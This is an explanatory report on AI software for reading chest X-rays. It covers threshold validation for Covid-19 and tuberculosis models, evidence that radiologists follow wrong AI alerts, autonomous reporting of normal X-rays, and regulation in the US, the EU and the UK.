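Makers sometimes share even less information. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026) studied a product at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria. They received only a yes or no for each finding, so they could not test thresholds other than the maker's.

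### What a local check takes

The number of infected patients needed to check a sensitivity follows from a standard formula, in which *S* is the expected sensitivity and *d* the margin of error:

*n* = 1.96² × *S* × (1 − *S*) / *d*²

A toolkit for setting tuberculosis thresholds, published by a research program based at WHO, uses this calculation. It requires 138 confirmed cases for a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of five points, according to *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey*. For a sensitivity of 70%, *Cost-effectiveness analysis of computer aided detection for tuberculosis in Ghana* gives 323 cases, plus the same number of people without the disease to check the specificity. The table shows the formula applied to a Covid-19 model.

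| Expected sensitivity | Infected patients needed | X-rays at 20.4% prevalence | X-rays at 4.8% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 138 | 680 | 2,900 |
| 80% | 246 | 1,200 | 5,100 |
| 70% | 323 | 1,600 | 6,700 |

The 12 Minnesota hospitals collected 258 X-rays of infected patients between January and March 2021, about 21 per hospital. That was too few for a single hospital to check its own threshold before the wave was over. Pooling the hospitals would have given enough cases but hidden a problem with one hospital's machines.

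To count missed cases, a hospital also has to test the patients whom the model classifies as negative. A hospital that swabs everyone (pathway A) already does this. A hospital that swabs only flagged patients (pathway B) can count its false alarms but not its missed cases. In the Ugandan study, people with scores below 0.1 gave no sputum, so the share of cases found at that threshold depended on an assumed tuberculosis rate among them. If 0.1% of them had tuberculosis, the threshold would have caught 89.9% of cases. If 0.3% did, it would have caught 74.5%. A hospital on pathway B would therefore have to swab a random sample of the patients classified as negative.

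Saliency maps, which DeGrave and colleagues used to look for shortcuts, are a poor substitute for such testing. Chapagai and colleagues combined the model's confidence with a measure of whether the map lay on the chest, but this hardly improved detection of its errors at any hospital.

The alert rate is much easier to monitor because it needs no test results. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a tuberculosis project in Manila that used it to adjust the threshold. Radiologists there had been sending 35% of people for a sputum test, about as many as the laboratory could handle. The team started with a CAD4TB threshold of 25, saw the alert rate reach 37.5% within two weeks, and raised the threshold to 28. After nearly eight months it raised the threshold to 32, and the alert rate fell below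 25%. The share of screened people found to have tuberculosis also fell, from 4.9% to 4.2%. The higher threshold may have missed cases, or the neighborhoods screened later may have had fewer, and it is impossible to tell which from the alert rate.

Holding the alert rate steady can do harm when an infection comes in waves. The idealized model with an AUC of 0.82, set to 80% sensitivity at 4.8% prevalence, flags 35% of patients. If prevalence rises to 20.4%, the alert rate should rise to 42%. A hospital that raised the threshold to get back to 35% would cut sensitivity to 73% during the wave. The automatic method that Roschewitz and colleagues propose carries the same risk. It realigns a model's scores with their old distribution, using about 250 breast-screening cases from a new machine and no diagnoses. It worked well when only the machine had changed, but it would also cancel the increase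 in alerts caused by a real rise in infections. Comparing the alert rate with the share of positive swabs helps to tell a real rise from other changes. If alerts jump and positive swabs do not, the more likely cause is the machine, the software or the mix of other illnesses.

No fixed interval for rechecking the threshold suits every hospital, but a new check makes sense after a hospital installs a new X-ray machine, updates its image software or adopts a new version of the model, and whenever prevalence has changed a lot, as it did in Minnesota in early 2021. In the South African survey, version 5 of CAD4TB matched the radiologist's sensitivity at a score of about 40 and version 6 at about 47, so keeping the old threshold after the upgrade would have unintentionally changed the results.

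Who may change the threshold depends on the product. In Manila, the project team changed it after consulting its staff and the city's health department, which ran the laboratories. Rudolph and colleagues recommend that users of products already approved for the European market adjust the threshold only where European rules allow it. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that thresholds can rarely be reset when a model moves between institutions. A hospital should therefore ask before buying whether it will see the scores and who can change the threshold. If only the maker can change it and a local check shows that it is wrong, the hospital's own remedy is to stop using the software until the maker changes it.

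## Should the model advise a clinician or decide alone?

Even with a sound threshold, a hospital has to decide whether a clinician looks at the X-ray before staff act on the model's result. The answer can differ for positive and negative results. A hospital could act on negative results at once and have a radiologist read every flagged X-ray, or isolate flagged patients at once and have a radiologist read the rest.

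### What each call has to achieve

If no radiologist reads the X-rays that the model calls negative, nobody catches its misses, so its sensitivity has to be very high. Low specificity does less harm here, because a radiologist still reads the flagged X-rays and a false alarm mainly takes up reading time. If staff isolate or treat flagged patients without a reading, nobody catches the false alarms, so the specificity has to be high instead. Setting the threshold to flag more X-rays therefore makes it safer to act on negative calls alone and riskier to act on positive calls alone.

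In the swab example from the discussion of thresholds, staff should skip the swab if a patient's chance of infection is below about 2%, and isolate the patient without a swab if it is above about 40%. For a rough calculation, suppose a hospital lets negative calls stand when fewer than 2% of the patients who receive them are infected, and positive calls when the PPV is at least 40%. The table shows how the idealized model with an AUC of 0.82 would have to perform to meet these limits.

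| Prevalence | Lowest sensitivity for acting on negatives alone | Patients cleared | Highest sensitivity for acting on positives alone | Patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20.4% | 98.5% | 15% | 78% | 40% |
| 4.8% | 68% | 77% | 18% | 2% |

No single threshold meets both conditions at either prevalence. At a prevalence of 20.4%, a threshold low enough to make negative calls reliable gives a PPV of 24%, and one high enough to make positive calls reliable leaves 7% of cleared patients infected. These conditions are also generous because they use group averages. Patients who score just below the threshold are more likely to be infected than the average cleared patient.

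Acting on negative calls is even harder because some infected patients have normal X-rays. Suppose again that a model always recognizes 60% of infected patients and cannot tell the other 40% from uninfected people. At 20.4% prevalence, about 9% of the patients it clears are infected. Lowering the threshold to catch more than 60% of infected patients doesn't reduce that share, because the model picks the extra patients at random. At 4.8% prevalence, just under 2% of cleared patients are infected. Such a model could act alone on its positive calls at a strict threshold, but it could clear patients alone only when the virus is rare.

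### Does a clinician's review make false alarms cheap?

One argument for setting the threshold to favor positive results was that a doctor would check the flagged patients and overturn the false alarms. But a doctor who relies on the same X-ray can also dismiss patients who are infected. Suppose the idealized model runs at 90% sensitivity on 1,000 patients, of whom 48 are infected, and a radiologist then reads the flagged X-rays with the pooled accuracy that Cochrane found for human readers.

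| | Infected patients found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 43 | 471 |
| Model, then a radiologist whose errors are independent of the model's | 32 | 126 |
| Model, then a radiologist who accepts 95% of right alerts and 80% of wrong ones | 41 | 377 |

The independent radiologist removes almost three-quarters of the false alarms but also dismisses 11 of the infected patients whom the low threshold was meant to catch, which leaves a combined sensitivity of 66%. The hospital could have reached the same sensitivity without a radiologist by raising the threshold, with about 180 false alarms. That is about 50 more than with the radiologist's review, and the difference would be smaller if the radiologist and the model misread the same images.

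The third row describes a radiologist who mostly follows the software. This preserves the lean toward catching cases, but also most of the false alarms. Which row is closer to practice depends on how radiologists respond to wrong advice.

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested this on chest X-rays, though for lung cancer rather than Covid-19. Six radiologists at an American hospital read the same 90 X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart, and said for each whether the patient needed a follow-up CT. Half of the patients had cancer. In the first session they had no help. In the other three they saw "Normal" or "Abnormal" on the image, supposedly from an AI program with an AUC above 0.85. In fact a researcher had chosen the labels and made 12 of them wrong, eight false alarms and four misses.

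| Images with a wrong label | No AI | With the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers labeled "Normal": share that radiologists missed | 2.7% | 20.7% to 33.0% |
| Healthy lungs labeled "Abnormal": share sent for a CT | 51.4% | 80.5% to 86.0% |

The ranges cover three ways of presenting the label. When the software appeared to draw a box around the suspicious area on images it called abnormal, radiologists missed 20.7% of the mislabeled cancers, compared with 33.0% without the box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved radiologists effort and left them more attention for the other images. Radiologists also accepted 86.0% of false alarms when they believed the hospital would keep the AI result in the patient's file, compared with 80.5% when they believed it would delete the result. Doctors may worry about a later lawsuit if they overrule the software on the record.

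The estimates are rough. Bernstein and colleagues excluded one radiologist who saw through the cover story, so the figures for misses come from five readers and four images. The healthy lungs were also hard cases, since readers sent half of them for a CT even without the model. Still, the experiment casts doubt on review as an easy way to correct the model's errors. Radiologists let through at least four out of five wrong alerts. They also missed cancers that they would have found on their own, so a model's miss can do harm even when a radiologist reads every X-ray.

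More recent work on other kinds of image has had similar results. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a study in which nine readers each read 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. Inexperienced readers called scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven of 30 when the software raised a false alarm. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without the false alarms.

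*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience gave readers less protection against wrong AI suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions, to build trust, and then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Most hospitals would not tolerate wrong suggestions on 30% of images from a product they had bought, but a Covid-19 model with a specificity of 70% would be wrong about as often.

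Warnings and explanations have not reliably stopped clinicians from following wrong AI advice. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians followed incorrect advice on chest X-rays even after researchers had told them that the system was unreliable. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, even when the advice came with explanatory pictures.

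However, an experiment with 227 radiologists and 324 chest X-rays suggests that radiologists give the AI's probabilities too little weight. Both findings can be true, because a radiologist who moves only part of the way toward the software's opinion loses some of the benefit of good advice but can still misread a borderline X-ray when the software is wrong. The form of the advice may also matter, since Bernstein's radiologists saw only the label "Abnormal", while the 227 saw a probability.

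*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* tested whether readers correct software more readily than they correct colleagues. A second reader checked a first opinion that came from either software or a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if it had come from the software. Yet final accuracy was lower with the software, 80.8% against 85.0%, because the software raised more false alarms at the threshold the researchers had set, and the second readers did not correct enough of them to make up the difference.

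### What happens over years of use

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied 117,063 CT scans for blood clots in the lungs, which 389 radiologists read in one hospital system before and after it introduced AI software. When the software detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the reading queue and shows an orange alert. The radiologists rejected 30% of these alerts in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate stayed level.

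Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have learned how often the alerts were right or started to defer to the software. Both explanations raise doubts about how well the radiologists reviewed the alerts. If the software and patients stayed the same and the radiologists judged the alerts correctly in the first year, they accepted 18 false alarms per 100 alerts in the second. If they instead judged correctly in the second year, they dismissed 18 real clots per 100 alerts in the first.

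The radiologists agreed with 97% of the software's negative calls and 84% of its positive ones. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues take this as a sign that radiologists accept negative results more readily. Some of the gap would exist even if the radiologists never saw the software's results, because most patients who have this scan do not have a clot, and two readers who usually answer "no" will mostly agree. Death rates after the scans hardly changed, but they are too crude a measure to show how many clots the radiologists missed or treated needlessly.

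The radiologists also differed widely, with some rejecting half of the alerts and others almost none, even after five years. A patient whom the software wrongly flags may therefore be treated or not depending on who is on duty. A hospital that uses a model in an advisory role has to measure how its readers respond to the model's calls, because the model's ROC curve does not show the combined sensitivity and specificity of model and reader.

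Staff may also stop paying attention after too many false alarms. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) saw a small version of this in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*. They showed 94 radiographers and students X-rays of arms and hands, with advice from a model that was right on only 12 of 21 examinations. The participants' trust in the model fell between the start and the end of the survey. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that radiologists who rarely moved the pointer over an alert to look at it agreed with 81% of the positive calls, compared with 91% among those who did so moderately often. They call the first group's behaviour passive bypass.

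Neither study spent long testing advice as poor as a Covid-19 model would give when the virus is rare. At 4.8% prevalence, a model with human-level accuracy would raise about seven false alarms for each correct alert. Staff would have good reason to doubt any single alert. If they began to ignore alerts in general, the model would lose the sensitivity that its developers had accepted those false alarms to gain.

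A clinician can add information that the X-ray lacks. Pearson's *Radiologists best AI at diagnosing COVID on chest X-rays* reports that the Minnesota team saw its model only as an adjunct, since a Covid-19 diagnosis depends largely on exposure, signs and symptoms. A doctor who knows that a flagged patient has long-standing heart failure and no fever can overrule the model for a reason unrelated to its errors. Review helps most when it adds such information or a swab result, and least when a tired radiologist looks at the same X-ray with the model's "Abnormal" label on it.

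### A model that only reordered the queue

At Singapore's national Covid-19 screening centre, an AI model's missed cases and false alarms did very little harm because a radiologist still read every X-ray and made the diagnosis. Sim, Ting and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic Performance of a Deep Learning Model*, trained a network to recognize pneumonia of any cause and connected it to the centre's reading system. The network labelled each new X-ray 1 for pneumonia or 0 for none, and flagged X-rays moved to the top of the radiologists' list.

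Sim and colleagues chose a threshold that avoided "over-diagnosing" pneumonia, because extra alerts might cloud the radiologists' judgment and use up scarce resources. Senior radiologists judged 189 of 3,714 X-rays to show pneumonia. The model found 149 of these, a sensitivity of 78.8%, and raised about 103 false alarms, for a specificity of 97.1% and a PPV of 59.1%. The team write that the threshold was meant to raise the NPV, but a stricter threshold raises the PPV and usually lowers the NPV.

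This favoured negative calls at the height of an epidemic, which made sense because a missed pneumonia kept its normal place in the queue and a radiologist read it a few minutes later. A false alarm moved ahead of other patients by the same few minutes. The gain was also small. The average time to a finished report fell from nine minutes in the three weeks before the change to seven in the three weeks after, at a centre whose target was one hour.

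In the same data, the model flagged only 48 of the 607 patients with a positive RT-PCR, so using it to decide who was infected would have cleared 92% of them. Its positive results were little help either, since about 19% of the patients it flagged (48 of roughly 252) were infected, compared with about 16% of everyone screened. Most patients were young men with few or no symptoms, whom the centre had found through contact tracing and mass testing in workers' dormitories. The model was built to detect pneumonia and did that well, but few of these patients had it.

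A newer Singapore programme, for general chest findings, lets doctors act a little earlier on negative results. *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences* describes a clinic that introduced it in January 2025 and takes 300 to 450 chest X-rays a month. When the software finds an X-ray normal, the family doctor may look at it and decide on care before the radiologist's report, which arrives by the next day. Abnormal X-rays go to a radiologist the same day. Because a radiologist reports on every X-ray, they can catch a finding the software missed within about a day.

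### Normal X-rays that no one reads

Advisory software saves radiologists little time. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a 2026 review, cites a study in which the software shortened the reading of a chest X-ray by 1.5 seconds, or 7.8 hours over 18,680 X-rays. Letting the software sign off normal X-rays without a radiologist reading them saves more time.

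*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies of software that sorts chest X-rays into normal and abnormal, rather than detecting Covid-19 specifically. Most of the studies simulated the sorting on old X-rays. Pooled sensitivity was 97.8% (95% confidence interval 94.8% to 99.1%) and pooled specificity was 94.8% (53.0% to 99.7%). The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as low but concluded that the technology was ready for clinical practice.

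The specificity interval is so wide because the studies differ greatly.

| Where | X-rays | Share abnormal | Misses | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates, visa screening | 1,309,443 | 1.5% | 749 | 354,308 | 96.2% | 72.5% |
| India | 1,012,851 | 0.3% | 1,011 | 4 | 66.7% | 100.0% |
| Moscow, preventive examinations | 575,549 | 45.2% | 290 | 0 | 99.9% | 100.0% |
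| Denmark, hospital patients | 1,529 | 71.9% | 10 | 309 | 99.1% | 28.0% |

In visa screening, the software's normal calls were much more reliable than its abnormal ones. It called 936,252 X-rays normal and was wrong about 749 of them, or one in 1,250, for an NPV of 99.9%. It called 373,191 abnormal and was right about 18,883, for a PPV of 5.1%. An abnormal call is therefore wrong about 19 times out of 20, too often to justify refusing a visa or starting treatment. But if the software cleared the X-rays it called normal and radiologists read the rest, they would have 71.5% fewer to read.

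As with Kuo and colleagues' Covid-19 model, a high NPV does not mean few misses when disease is rare. The Indian software also had an NPV of 99.9%, but it missed a third of the abnormal X-rays. In the visa screening, 749 of 19,632 abnormal X-rays were missed, so one in 26 people with a finding would have gone home without a reading.

The Moscow result needs particular caution. The software raised no false alarms on 315,201 normal X-rays, and no other large study comes close to that at such a high sensitivity. The review rates the Moscow study's risk of bias as low and treats its results as the benchmark for practice, but three of the review's eight authors, Vasilev, Bazhin and Vladzymyrskyy, also worked on the study.

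The share of abnormal X-rays, 45.2%, is also oddly high for preventive examinations, where Vasilev and colleagues put the usual range at 1% to 20%. The study may have counted as truly abnormal every X-ray that the software did not clear. If the real share was between 1% and 20%, the software raised between 145,000 and 255,000 false alarms, and its specificity was between 55% and 68%. This explanation is a guess, but it would make the Moscow results consistent with the other studies. Only 290 of the 315,491 X-rays that the software cleared would still be misses.

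Vasilev and colleagues propose a safeguard in which two independent programs read each X-ray and a radiologist reviews it if either program reports a finding. They expect this to eliminate all clinically significant errors while reducing the savings from 43.7% of costs to 40.4%. Eliminating them all would require that the two programs never miss the same X-ray. As with combinations of Covid-19 models, programs tend to find the same cases hard, so a second program would probably catch only some of the 290 misses.

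The software saves less reading for hospital patients. In hospital studies, its pooled sensitivity was 96.2% and its specificity was 70%. In Denmark, it reached 99.1% sensitivity by calling 92% of all X-rays abnormal, so it would have cleared only 130 of 1,529. The original radiology reports had a sensitivity of 72.3% for the same abnormalities. Leaving an X-ray unread makes patients less safe only if a radiologist would have found what the software missed, and these results suggest that radiologists miss many abnormalities too.

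Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, also warn that radiologists who see mostly abnormal X-rays may lose their feel for what a normal one looks like, and that the remaining work is harder and more tiring. Radiologists in Milan called more X-rays positive as Covid-19 became more common among their patients. Removing normal X-rays from the list also raises the share of disease among those left to read, which in the visa screening would have risen from 1.5% to 5.1%.

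Once radiologists stop reading the X-rays that the software clears, nobody notices its misses. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the cleared X-rays. At the visa-screening rate, a hospital would have to read 12,500 of them to find about ten misses. A small hospital could not do that in a year, so it would need to pool its results with others that use the same software.

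None of this carries over easily to Covid-19, because many infected patients have normal X-rays. In 2020, a hospital could have let software correctly report coughing patients' X-rays as normal on its own, but it would still have had to swab every one of those patients.

### Tuberculosis screening without a radiologist

Tuberculosis programmes have gone further than hospitals in letting software act without a reader. Since 2021, WHO has accepted software in place of human readers when programmes screen people aged 15 and over. In the South African, Ugandan and Manila projects that reset their thresholds, people who scored above the threshold had a sputum test, and those who scored below it usually had no further testing. The software therefore decides negatives alone, while a laboratory checks every positive. This is pathway B with a tuberculosis test in place of the swab.

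Menon and Koura summarize what programmes gain from the software. In Cambodia, a community programme for people over 55, people with symptoms and others at high risk compared software with human reading. Software would have cut the human readers' workload by 21% and laboratory tests by 15%, while finding 95% of laboratory-confirmed cases. At a clinic in Karachi, using the software to decide who needed a laboratory test cut costs by 19% to 37%. It also prevented the loss of 3% to 4% more years of healthy life than microscopy or laboratory testing without the software.

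The software avoids fewer laboratory tests when patients are already ill. At a hospital in Lima, qXR had a sensitivity of 91% for tuberculosis but a specificity of only 32% among inpatients with a cough or other risk factors. If 10% of 1,000 such patients had tuberculosis, the software would flag 703 for a laboratory test. The other 297 would go untested, including nine with the disease. Hospital patients have many other lung problems, which cause false alarms in tuberculosis screening as they do for Covid-19 models.

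The misses are harder to justify than the false alarms, which the laboratory corrects. The main defence is that without software many of these people would have no reading at all. Where radiologists are scarce, software that misses 5% of cases may still leave far fewer undetected than a long wait for a radiologist would. The same argument applied to Covid-19 in places with X-ray machines but neither swabs nor radiologists, though not in hospitals that could swab every patient.

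Lung cancer screening in Japan-style double reading, where two people read each X-ray, shows why the follow-up matters.

In *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?*, three programs found more suspected cancers than the human first readers. The programs also raised 65 to 147 false alarms per 1,000 examinations, compared with two for the human readers. In that setting, the second reader rather than a laboratory has to dismiss the false alarms, with all the weaknesses of review described above.

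### What the rules allow

In 2020, the ACR and WHO both advised against diagnosing Covid-19 from an image alone when a viral test was available. Sim and colleagues also cite an ACR warning that a normal chest CT does not rule the infection out. This advice ruled out relying on imaging alone either to diagnose or to exclude Covid-19, and it applied to radiologists as much as to software.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that analyses medical images as a medical device. The American College of Radiology reports that guidance of 6 January 2026 confirmed this for any function that produces diagnostic recommendations from images. Most such products reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices this way in 2025, according to AuntMinnie's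 *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*.

A petition of October 2025 asked the agency to exempt several types of radiology software from this review under certain conditions. According to the FDA notice, these types cover software that helps to detect or diagnose disease and software that sorts images and notifies staff. The agency refused in a letter of 1 April 2026. It cited uneven performance between devices, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. ACR's comments on the petition described qualified users as people trained to interpret the images without the device.

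American approvals in 2026 are still for software that assists a clinician. In September the FDA cleared a chest X-ray product from DeepHealth as computer-aided detection, which marks suspected abnormalities (*FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, Imaging Technology News, 2026). Other companies want software to write the first version of the report. *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026) describes a planned feature, given the FDA's breakthrough designation, that would draft preliminary reports covering more than 100 findings. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced the same status for that company's drafting software in late November. The designation speeds up the FDA's review but does not permit sale.

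The American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Radiological Society of North America had earlier asked the FDA to hold off on creating any route for autonomous software, including software that identifies normal examinations (Ridley, *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*). They argued that nobody had criteria for showing that such software works across hospitals. In December 2026 ACR launched an accreditation programme for radiology facilities that use AI (Imaging Technology News, *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program*, 2026).

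The European Union allows more autonomy, but only for X-rays that the software finds normal. ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received a class IIb CE mark in 2022, which lets Oxipit sell it in Europe for autonomous analysis of chest X-rays (Sectra's *Oxipit*). It writes reports without a radiologist for X-rays that it confidently finds normal, and leaves the rest for radiologists to read. Oxipit told AuntMinnie that the software had processed more than 500,000 X-rays in pilots with 99% sensitivity and no clinically relevant errors (*Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI*). The Swedish company Sectra bought Oxipit in April 2026.

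A CE mark does not determine what a hospital may do under national law. Nash and colleagues explain that the United Kingdom's regulations on medical radiation require a human operator to sign off each report, so autonomous reporting is illegal there. Patients also have a right under data protection law to opt out of significant decisions that a machine makes alone, so a hospital would have to build that choice into its procedures. It is also unclear who is responsible for a mistake. Manufacturers' instructions usually make the clinician responsible, which makes little sense when no clinician saw the X-ray. Nash and colleagues also cite a survey in which 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology and 5% supported autonomous AI.
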